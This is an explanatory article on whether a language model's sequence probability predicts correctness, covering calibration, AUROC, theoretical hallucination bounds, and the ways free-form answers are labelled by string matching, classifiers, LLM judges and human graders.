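# Does a language model's probability for its own answer predict whether the answer is right, and who decides what is right?

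## Sequence probability, correctness labels and how the link between them is scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every word or word-part that could come next. A chat assistant writes an answer by repeating this step, so each piece of the answer has a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, called its sequence probability, and takes little extra computation. Language models produce fluent false statements that readers cannot easily tell from true ones, so researchers and companies would like to use a low sequence probability as a warning that somebody should check the answer. This works only to the extent that more probable answers are right more often. To measure that, a person or a program has to judge whether each answer is right.

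### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A language model predicts tokens. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, though some words split into several tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates prediction with the text "So long and thanks for". The example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program picks "all", it appends the word and runs the model again on the longer text, where "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

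A language model also answers questions by predicting the next word. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin" once "Charles" has been added to the text. Jurafsky and Martin attribute this to the training data, which contain many questions followed by their answers. The procedure doesn't include a check of whether the answer is true.

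For an answer with tokens t₁ to t_T, the sequence probability is

p(answer | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × p(t_T | prompt, t₁, …, t_T₋₁)

where the prompt is the text that the model starts from. This is the chance that the model, run once at random on that prompt, would write exactly this string. The chance that the string is a right answer is another matter, and Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, point out that generating an answer yields no number of that second kind. Anyone who uses sequence probability to judge an answer is using it as a stand-in.

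The probability of a long answer is tiny because it is the product of many token probabilities below one. For example, a hundred tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.006. People therefore usually work with the logarithm of this product, called the log-probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. Sorting answers by log-probability gives the same order as sorting them by probability, because a larger number has a larger logarithm.

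Long answers get low scores partly because they are long, and taking logarithms does not fix this. No token has a probability above one, so an extra token can never raise the product of the token probabilities. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents both the plain sum of log-probabilities and a common alternative, which divides that sum by the number of tokens, T. Exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, p(answer | prompt)^(1/T), known as the length-normalised probability. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the reciprocal of this quantity (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*), so a low perplexity means a high length-normalised probability.

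Sequence probability and length-normalised probability can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 has a sequence probability of 0.72 (the product) and a length-normalised probability of 0.85 (the geometric mean). For an answer of six tokens with probability 0.9 each, the scores are 0.53 and 0.90. The shorter answer therefore ranks first by sequence probability but second by length-normalised probability.

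I would not call either order the correct one: → 

averaging removes the penalty for length, but easy tokens can then pull a score up. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured how strongly five open models concentrate their next-token probabilities on a few candidates. The concentration was higher for punctuation, digits and mathematical symbols than for word-like tokens, and higher for the later pieces of a split word than for its first piece. Once a model has written the first half of a long name, the second half is nearly forced. An answer with more formatting or more long words can thus get a higher average without being any more accurate.

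### Greedy answers and samples

A model returns only probabilities, and a separate decoding method turns them into text. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, *Text Generation*, 2024). The resulting answer need not be the most probable one overall. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and produces an answer with probability 0.30, although one with probability 0.36 was available. Finding the most probable answer would mean searching an enormous number of possible answers, so *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) approximates it with greedy decoding. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for wanting the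 most probable answer, deriving its negative log-probability as a measure of the model's uncertainty. Scoring one answer also takes much less compute than scoring many.

Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" would follow "So long and thanks for" about 44% of the time. Repeated runs give different answers to the same question. Ren and colleagues drew four answers per question, while Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, drew thirty. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, this amounts to squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one, which raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and lowers "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. Because temperature changes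 the probabilities, two sequence probabilities are comparable only if both were computed at the same temperature.

### Reference answers and correctness labels

To find out whether probable answers are right, researchers usually start from a dataset that gives a reference answer for each question. SQuAD, for example, pairs its questions with passages that contain the answers, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. A reference answer is often only one of several correct wordings. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, give the example of a question asking whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in Shakespeare. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are both right, and "Jessica" is wrong. If the dataset records only "Shylock", researchers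 need a way to decide whether the longer wording agrees with it.

The correctness label is a verdict, right or wrong, on one of the model's answers. It can come from a string-matching program, a second language model acting as judge, or a human reader. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for the label and for whether the answer is truly correct, because the label is an estimate and can be wrong. Studies measure correctness using the label, so when one reports a strong link between probability and correctness, the link is strictly between probability and the study's own labels.

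### Scoring the ranking

Once every answer has a score and a label, researchers most often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The curve plots the share of right answers above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

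Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answers at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than both wrong answers, which accounts for four pairs. The right answer at 0.4 scores higher than the wrong answer at 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.6. The right answer therefore has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

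AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing probabilities with log-probabilities leaves it unchanged, while dividing by length can change it by reordering the answers. It doesn't measure how many answers are right, so a weak model and a strong one can have the same AUROC. It can also fall below 0.5. When Ren and colleagues scored answers to TruthfulQA from PaLM 2 Large, a 2023 Google model, sequence probability had an AUROC of about 0.40, meaning that wrong answers tended to be more probable than right ones. Length normalisation raised it to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

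The choice of tokens also affects the AUROC. Alves and Vermeersch had a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, write its answers in a fixed format with separate fields for a short answer and a more detailed one. Almost all their questions came from SQuAD. The average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when taken over the tokens in the short answer, but only 0.64 when taken over the whole output, including formatting. An AUROC for "the model's probability" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens were included.

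### Calibration and selective answering

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are right, and likewise for every other value the score takes. A score can be calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and it can rank them perfectly without being calibrated. If 70 of 100 answers are right and all 100 get a score of 0.7, the score is perfectly calibrated. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) makes this point about any model that always outputs the base rate. But every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score is useless for picking out errors. If instead every right answer has a score of 0.2 and every wrong one 0.1, the ranking is perfect but the calibration is very poor.

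Researchers commonly summarise calibration by the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps. Alves and Vermeersch found that a model's stated confidence can come close to the constant score in practice. When they prompted the model to state its confidence along with its answer, its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.07, against 0.11 for the average log-probability. But stated confidence was only a little better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and it took just eight distinct values across 10,705 answers.

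Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. With some labelled examples, one can fit an increasing curve that maps raw scores to observed frequencies of correct answers, but the curve leaves the answers in the same order, so it cannot improve the ranking. This is a good reason to look at AUROC first, especially for sequence probability, because a long answer's 0.006 is not a sensible estimate of its chance of being right. Lamb and colleagues object that research on uncertainty over the meanings of answers has focused too much on ranking and largely neglected calibration. Their objection is strong wherever someone will read the score as a probability.

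The main practical use of a score is selective answering, in which the system accepts an answer if its score is above a threshold and refuses if it is below. When it refuses, the system can say "I don't know", as Ren and colleagues suggest, or pass the case to a human reviewer. In the five-answer example, accepting everything gives three right answers out of five. A threshold of 0.5 accepts the answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, of which two are right. Raising the threshold to 0.65 leaves two answers, both right, but the system then refuses three of the five questions, including one it had answered correctly.

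If a score is calibrated, the operator can choose a threshold directly, since accepting only answers above 0.9 implies an expected accuracy of at least 90%. For an uncalibrated score, someone has to find the threshold on a labelled sample, as Alves and Vermeersch do. They state that their method does not guarantee an error rate on new answers.

### Across questions and within one question

The five answers in the example could come from five different questions, or they could be five samples for the same question. The AUROC would be 0.83 either way, but it would measure different things. Across questions, it measures whether the model is more likely to be right on the questions it answers with higher probability. For a single question, it measures whether the more probable of two answers to the same prompt, such as "Shylock" and "Jessica", is more likely to be right.

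A score can separate right answers from wrong ones very well when answers to different questions are pooled, yet do no better than chance within each question. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten have a score of one. Only one answer to the hard question is right, and all ten have a score of zero. Pooling the twenty answers gives 100 pairs of a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher score in 81 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher score in one, and 18 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.9. Within each question all the scores are equal, so the AUROC is 0.5.

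A score can be well calibrated even if it cannot distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each, and gave every answer a score equal to its question's chance of a right answer. Although this score ignored the answers' content, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 with a calibration error of 0.01.

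Whether a score should compare answers across questions or within one question depends on its use. A company that sends doubtful answers to reviewers needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones across different questions, and a score that only tracks question difficulty may work well. A program that samples several answers to a question and keeps the most probable one needs a score that separates right from wrong among answers to the same question. So does a training method that rewards a model for its more probable answers to a prompt.

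Taubenfeld and colleagues showed that the difference has practical effects. They sampled many answers to each question and took a vote, with each answer weighted by a confidence score. One score was the model's own rating of its answer as 0 or 1. Another was the probability the model gave to the token "1" when asked for such a rating. After adjustment, the plain rating had the lower calibration error, 0.005 against 0.030. But between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the plain rating favoured the right one only 52.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the token probability. With ten samples per question, weighting by the token probability cut the computation needed for a given accuracy by 46%, while weighting by the plain rating cut it by 10%.

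The same split appears in scores computed directly from next-token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues tested four such scores on five models, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and every combination did better across questions than within them. These scores summarise how probability is spread over candidate tokens, so they are related to sequence probability but differ from it. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) studies sequence probability directly and also separates the two comparisons.

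A benchmark that takes one greedy answer per question can measure the link between probability and correctness only across questions. Measuring it within a question requires several sampled answers, with at least one right and one wrong, so that there are pairs to compare. Researchers combine the questions that meet this condition in different ways. Zhou and colleagues compute an AUROC for each question and weight all questions equally. Taubenfeld and colleagues pool all the pairs of right and wrong answers, which gives more weight to questions the model gets right about half the time. With thirty samples, a question with fifteen right answers contributes 225 pairs, while a question with one wrong answer contributes 29.

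## Theory: when a likely answer should be a right one

The definition of sequence probability doesn't refer to truth, so any link between the two has to come from training. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text, adjusting its parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts x, where p̂(x) is the model's probability for x. Giving more probability to text that occurs often lowers the loss, but leaves less for text that occurs rarely or never, because probabilities sum to one. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the source of the text. If people mostly write true things, true answers should therefore get more probability than false ones.

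Zenn and Geiping call this expectation natural but too simple. They point out that beam search, a decoding method that tracks several partial answers at once to find a highly probable complete one, often makes the output worse.

The argument depends on three claims, each of which can be false. For each question, the training text has to contain the right answer more often than any wrong one. The model has to match that text closely. And the answer that most texts give has to be the most probable string.

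### Errors in the training text

The argument requires the true answer to be the most common one for each question, but "mostly true" describes only an average over all the text. Suppose 95% of the statements in a corpus are true, but 70% of the passages that answer one particular question repeat a misconception. A perfectly fitted model gives the misconception a probability of 0.70 and the truth at most 0.30. More training on the same text would not help, because it would only move the misconception's probability closer to 0.70.

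In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe such cases as "garbage in, garbage out" and cite several studies in which models reproduced errors from their training data. Such errors may be why Ren and colleagues found wrong answers to TruthfulQA's questions more probable than right ones.

### Why a well-fitted model still makes errors

Now suppose the training text contains no errors at all. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model fitted well to it will still produce some, at least where the text leaves right and wrong answers indistinguishable. They relate writing valid text to the task of sorting given strings into valid and erroneous ones. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. In the sorting task, half of the strings come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E.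 Any language model can do this task if one calls a string valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of strings in E. If the resulting classifier is wrong at a rate m, then

error rate of the model's own output ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often strings above the threshold occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training text.

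The proof treats strings above and below the threshold separately. Each erroneous string above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting task, but the model gives it a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. Below the threshold, the misclassified strings are the valid ones. If they make up a share b of the training text, they make up b/2 of the sorting task. At least a share b − δ of the model's output must fall below the threshold. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output there, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors. Adding the errors above and below the threshold gives the bound.

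A large δ would make the bound uninformative, but ordinary training keeps δ small. Suppose strings above the threshold make up 40% of the training text but only 30% of the model's output. Scaling up the model's probabilities for all those strings, and scaling down the rest to compensate, would lower the cross-entropy loss. Training that can make this adjustment will therefore tend to close the gap.

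A model has no way to sort valid strings from erroneous ones when nothing in the text distinguishes them. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no basis for preferring one of the 365 dates. Alan Turing's estimator indicates how common such cases are. It puts the probability that the next item from a source will be new at roughly the share of items in the sample that have occurred exactly once. Kalai and Vempala (2023) used this estimator in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to show that models that predict text well should produce falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

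Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". They expect a base model, one trained only to predict text, to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in its training text. The exact bound is slightly lower because it subtracts some corrections. With 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million training examples and a δ of zero, these come to about 2 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 18% with 99% probability. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns agree with the earlier form of the theory.

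Sequence probability can still separate right answers from wrong ones when errors are unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues construct a model that nearly attains the bound. It memorises every birthday in its training text and divides its probability evenly over all 365 dates for everyone else. If it always answers, known birthdays have a probability of 1 and guesses about 0.003, so sequence probability separates right answers from errors almost perfectly across questions. It can't identify the right date for an unknown birthday, because all 365 dates have the same probability.

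So the theorem sets a minimum for the total probability of errors, but doesn't determine the probability of any single error. Because δ compares two totals at a single threshold, a small δ doesn't mean that answers with a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Even a model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero.

Highly probable errors need another cause, such as a model's inability to represent the pattern in its text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should lead to "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" to "his mind". The trigram model uses only "out of", so it gives the same probabilities in both cases. If the two prompts are equally common, at least half of its completions are wrong. It could give "his mind" a probability of 0.9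 after both prompts, and its wrong answer for "She" would then have a probability of 0.9. Larger models have subtler limits. In ten trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 always answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK.

The bound also allows a model to make no errors if its δ is large. For example, a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors, but its δ is large. However, Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to avoid errors. They consider how much probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data. If true statements are rare, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, then any model that produces unseen statements will very probably produce false ones, and more training data alone does not change this.

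The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true suits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model can learn from the rules that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen that comparison. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore allow some unseen statements to be more plausible than others. If each plausible candidate has an even chance of being true, a model drawing on them produces, on average, one new truth for every new falsehood.

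The Kalai–Vempala framework also gives "true" a special meaning. Das and Srivastava point out that it counts any statement the source of the training text can produce as a fact. For a model trained on Wikipedia, that includes Wikipedia's mistakes.

### Length and wording

Even a model that puts most of its probability on the right meaning can have a wrong answer as its most probable string. Sequence probability belongs to a string of tokens, and for a given question it is the product of two factors:

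p(string) = p(meaning) × p(wording | meaning)

Only p(meaning) bears directly on truth. A long answer usually has a low p(wording | meaning), since the model could have phrased it in many other ways. A model might give "Darwin" a probability of 0.5 and a particular twenty-word sentence naming Darwin a probability of 0.0001, although both are right. A short wrong answer to another question can easily have a probability between those two.

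Short answers have the same problem when they can be worded in several ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, observed that strings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they refer to the same thing. Suppose the right answer to a question is the United States, and a model gives "the United States", "the US", "the USA" and "America" a probability of 0.15 each, "Canada" 0.25, and fifteen other wrong strings 0.01 each. The most probable string is "Canada", even though the right meaning has a total probability of 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 and an answer sampled from these probabilities would be right 60% of the time.

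Splitting also distorts comparisons across questions. If the right answer to another question has only one usual wording, and the model gives its meaning a probability of 0.60, that one string gets all of it. The right answers to the two questions then score 0.15 and 0.60, though the model gives their meanings the same probability.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that splitting probability among synonyms cannot change the top answer to a multiple-choice question if the probability outside the listed choices is smaller than the gap between the top two. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45. With "Canada" and "the United States" as the listed choices, the gap is 0.10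 and the probability outside them is 0.60, so the condition fails. By the same reasoning, a string with more than half of the probability always expresses the most probable meaning, so splitting can change the winner only when no string has more than half.

Removing the competition does not guarantee better answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three multiple-choice datasets and found that showing the choices in the prompt greatly raised the total probability on them, but substantially lowered accuracy for some models, including OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie. Another remedy is to add up the probabilities of equivalent wordings, which can help only if the right meaning has the largest total.

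### What the zero-one score justifies

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter's case for scoring the most likely string, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, rests on three assumptions:

- The training text comes from a distribution that some setting of the model's parameters would reproduce exactly.
- Nobody knows this ideal setting, so an average over all possible settings w̃ stands in for it, with each setting weighted by how plausible the training text makes it.
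- The answers come from sampling the model in use, which has parameters w.

The derivation starts from a scoring rule S(q, y), a penalty for a distribution q when the answer turns out to be y. A scoring rule is proper if no distribution has a lower expected penalty than the one the answers really come from. Write p_w for the model's distribution over answers to a given prompt, and p_w̃ for the distribution under another setting. The total uncertainty is the expected score, with y drawn from p_w:

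total = E_w̃ E_y [S(p_w̃, y)]

Adding and subtracting the expected penalty for the model's own distribution splits this in two:

total = E_y [S(p_w, y)] + E_w̃ E_y [S(p_w̃, y) − S(p_w, y)]

The first term, entropy, is the uncertainty that would remain if the model in use were the ideal one. The second, divergence, is the penalty added because other plausible settings give different probabilities.

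Everything so far holds for any proper scoring rule. If the penalty is −log q(y), the entropy term is the Shannon entropy of the model's answers, and estimating it takes many samples. The zero-one score is simpler. Its penalty is 0 if y is the most likely string under q, and 1 otherwise. Let y* be the most likely string under w, and ỹ* the most likely string under w̃. A sample from the model matches y* with probability p_w(y*), and matches ỹ* with probability p_w(ỹ*), so

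entropy term = 1 − p_w(y*)

divergence term = p_w(y*) − E_w̃ [p_w(ỹ*)]

total = 1 − E_w̃ [p_w(ỹ*)]

(The paper's printed formula for the score has an extra factor, which would make the entropy term p_w(y*) × (1 − p_w(y*)). The ordinary zero-one penalty gives the result that the paper states.)

Computing the divergence term would require averaging over every plausible setting of billions of parameters, so the paper leaves it out. The remaining term is one minus the probability of the most likely string. That string's negative log-probability ranks questions in the same order and can be approximated using a greedy answer. In the paper's experiments, this approximation did well against measures that need ten samples.

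The total in this derivation is the chance that a sampled answer differs from the most probable string under an idealised model of the training text. Nothing in the derivation establishes that this string is true, so we have to assume it is before reading the total as the chance of a wrong answer. If the text consistently repeats a falsehood, a good model may give that falsehood a probability of 0.95, and the measured uncertainty is then only 0.05. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* itself acknowledges that low uncertainty does not guarantee a correct answer when the training data are consistent but inaccurate.

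Setting aside the divergence term also understates the uncertainty, most of all for rare facts. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to one date for a person whose birthday its training text never mentions, and spreads the other 0.1 over the remaining dates. Suppose also that the other plausible parameter settings favour different dates, evenly distributed over the year. The average of p_w(ỹ*) is then 1/365, so the total uncertainty is about 0.997. The entropy term is only 0.10, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the divergence term, which nobody computes.

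### Sharpening and the covariance within a prompt

The zero-one result gives one number per question, so it supports comparing questions with each other. Many decoding methods instead move probability between answers to the same question, from less probable ones to more probable ones. Zenn and Geiping analyse a clean version of this, which raises the probability of every complete answer s to a power α and rescales:

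p_α(s) = p(s)^α / Z_α

where Z_α makes the probabilities sum to one. At α = 1 this is the original model, and larger values sharpen the distribution. Let f(s) be 1 if s is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that the average of f is the expected accuracy on this prompt. Then

d/dα (expected accuracy) = Cov(f, log p)

with the covariance taken over answers to this one prompt, under p_α. The identity takes two steps to derive. The derivative of log p_α(s) with respect to α is log p(s) minus its average under p_α. Each answer's probability therefore grows in proportion to how far its log-probability exceeds the average, and summing this growth over the right answers gives the covariance. Sharpening a little raises accuracy if right answers to the prompt have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones on average, and lowers it if they have lower ones.

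The covariance can change sign as α increases. In the United States example, accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.62 at α = 1.5, because mild sharpening mainly removes the fifteen rare wrong strings. It then falls to 0.58 at α = 2 and 0.34 at α = 4 as "Canada" gains probability, and approaches zero as α grows further. The expected log-probability of the answers never falls during sharpening, because its derivative is a variance, which cannot be negative. A method can therefore produce more probable answers that are less often right.

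Lowering the temperature rescales the probabilities separately at each token, so the identity does not carry over directly.

A positive link between probability and correctness across questions does not determine the sign of their covariance within each question. For example, suppose an easy question has two right wordings at 0.5 each, and a hard question has a wrong string at 0.4 and six other strings at 0.1 each, of which two are right. If a model answers both questions many times, the pooled answers have an AUROC of about 0.88 and an average accuracy of 0.60. Sharpening with α = 2 leaves accuracy on the easy question at 1 but cuts it on the hard one from 0.20 to 0.09, so the average falls to about 0.55. Sharpening does not move probability between questions, so it cannot exploit the difference between them that produces the high AUROC. The example is artificial, but Zenn and Geiping's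 measurements show a similar pattern, with mostly positive correlations across questions and correlations centred on zero within them.

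## How free-form answers are labelled right or wrong, and how often the labels err

Theoretical work can assume that the right answers are known, but an experimenter has to label thousands of freely worded answers, usually with only a reference answer to go by. Most labelling methods therefore check whether an answer is equivalent to the reference answer, meaning that both mean the same thing in reply to the question. This is easier than checking whether the answer is true.

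*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that the methods label differently. The reference answer is "8 September 2010", the release date of a video game. The model answered "Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010", which any human reader would call right.

### Matching words

Exact match labels an answer right only if it is the same string as the reference answer. Programs usually convert both to lower case and delete punctuation and articles first, but the Amnesia sentence still fails because it contains other words. For long answers from chat models, Wang and colleagues used a looser rule that accepts any answer containing the reference answer. This rule can still reject a right answer, because "September 8" and "8 September" are different strings. It can also accept a false answer, such as "It was not released on 8 September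 2010", which contains the reference answer.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the model's answer, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Without its article, the Amnesia sentence has nine words, including all three from the reference answer. Its precision is 3/9 and its recall 3/3, so its F1 is 0.50.

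ROUGE-L, a measure from research on summaries, uses the same formula but takes word order into account. It counts the words in the longest sequence that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The day and month are swapped, so the longest such sequence has only two words, for example "September 2010". ROUGE-L normally keeps articles, so the sentence has ten words. Precision is 2/10, recall is 2/3, and the score is 0.31.

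A threshold turns either score into a label. The scores for two other answers show how badly this can go:

| Model's answer | True? | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010 | yes | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| September 8, 2010 | yes | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 September 2011 | no | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L labels all three answers right. With 0.5, it rejects the true sentence and accepts the false date. No threshold on either measure can accept the sentence and reject the false date, because the false date scores higher. Both measures weight every word equally, although here a single digit separates the true answer from the false one. They also give zero to a right answer that shares no words with the reference answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) mentions "the FBI" as a valid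 answer when the dataset has "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

The best threshold for token F1 varies with the data, and a poor choice causes many more errors. For *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 1,688 answers that Flan-T5 XL, a Google model, gave to questions from ROPES, a reading comprehension dataset. The F1 labels differed from the human labels on 303 answers at a threshold of 0.3, on 51 at 0.5 and on 100 at 0.7. Exact match rejected 102 right answers, so F1 made half as many errors as exact match at 0.5 and about three times as many at 0.3.

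### Embeddings and trained classifiers

Embedding similarity is meant to compare meanings. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The program accepts the answer if the two lists are similar enough. BERTScore, a common variant, embeds each token separately, pairs it with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities.

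These methods handle synonyms and reordering well, but they can give a high score to an answer that is related to the right one without being equivalent. Two dates a year apart appear in much the same contexts, so their embeddings are likely to be close. Extra information in a right answer can also lower its score. With a threshold of 0.5, BERTScore matched Wang and colleagues' human labels on only 68% to 76% of answers to Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches.

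Another approach is to train a classifier on pairs of answers that people have marked as equivalent or not. BEM, which Google researchers built in 2022 from SQuAD questions, takes the question, the reference answer and the model's answer as input. On ROPES it disagreed with Li and colleagues' labels on 702 of the 1,688 answers, far more than token F1 did at any of the three thresholds. It accepted "Thursday" when the reference answer was "Wednesday", and "less" when it was "more". Li and colleagues attribute this to how ROPES differs from the SQuAD questions BEM was trained on.

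Their own classifier, CFMatch, is much simpler and takes up less than a megabyte. It takes the words of the question and both answers, along with the token F1, precision and recall, and converts a weighted sum of these into a probability that the two answers are equivalent. In effect, it learns different F1 thresholds for different kinds of question.

The choice among these methods can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, scored 4% on Natural Questions by exact match, 52% by CFMatch and 83% by a BERT classifier similar to BEM.

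### LLM judges

An LLM judge is prompted to compare the model's answer with a reference answer. Wang and colleagues give the judge the question, the reference answers and the model's answer, and ask it to reply "Yes" or "No". Other prompts also define which answers count as equivalent. One in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), which follows the official grader of a science benchmark, allows 6.69 for 6.7, rearranged algebra and alternative names for a compound. One in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) accepts an answer if any part of it agrees with the right one. These rules help define what counts as right in a study, so the same answer can pass under one prompt and fail under another.

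Some judges can give verdicts other than right or wrong. In *SENECA* (2026), the judge rates consistency with the reference answer from 0 to 100, and the program keeps the highest rating if there are several reference answers. A researcher who needs a right-or-wrong label has to choose a cut-off, as with ROUGE-L. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), the judge can reply "uncertain", which counts as not correct.

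Judges get a reference answer because it takes less knowledge to see that two answers agree than to answer the question. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites research finding that judges without one tend to accept too many wrong answers. Even with a reference answer, a judge can rely on what it learned in training instead. Wang and colleagues asked a model for the first chief minister of West Bengal. The reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh, but the judge, GPT-3.5, accepted the model's answer, Bidhan Chandra Roy. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 used its own knowledge and overlooked the reference answer.

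This kind of error is a particular problem for research on confidence, because a judge trained on much the same text as the model may share its misconceptions and so mark as right some false answers to which the model gives a high probability. The risk is greatest when a model judges itself, as in *Prefix Consistency*, which lists this among its limitations. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies failures that come from judges' own knowledge, and describes the ideal judge as one that decides by the reference answer in its prompt.

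A judge cannot set its knowledge aside entirely, though. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about the former name of Beijing. The dataset's answer is "Peking" and the model's is "Jicheng", another old name for the city. A judge needs to know something about Beijing to connect the two. It therefore has to use its knowledge to interpret the reference answer but not to overrule it, and a one-line instruction may not reliably get it to do this.

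*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) combines two methods for search questions. It runs exact match first and sends only the answers that fail to a judge. This saves computation and recovers correct answers that are worded differently. The judge cannot reject an exact match, but exact matches are rarely wrong.

### Human readers and the rules of equivalence

Researchers test all of these methods against human readers, but they give readers different tasks. Kamalloo and colleagues had readers judge whether the answer to a question was true. The readers could use a search engine, and did not know which system had produced the answer or whether it was the dataset's own. Wang and colleagues had readers compare each answer with the reference answer, and these readers kept to the reference even in some cases where it was factually wrong, so they could label a true answer wrong.

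Graders also need rules for borderline cases. Li and colleagues largely adapted theirs from the rules of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz, and of National Academic Quiz Tournaments, which runs competitions for schools and colleges. Their seven rules cover other names for the same thing, numbers and dates, missing detail, extra detail, similar wording with a different meaning, irrelevant or inaccurate answers, and right answers that the dataset omits.

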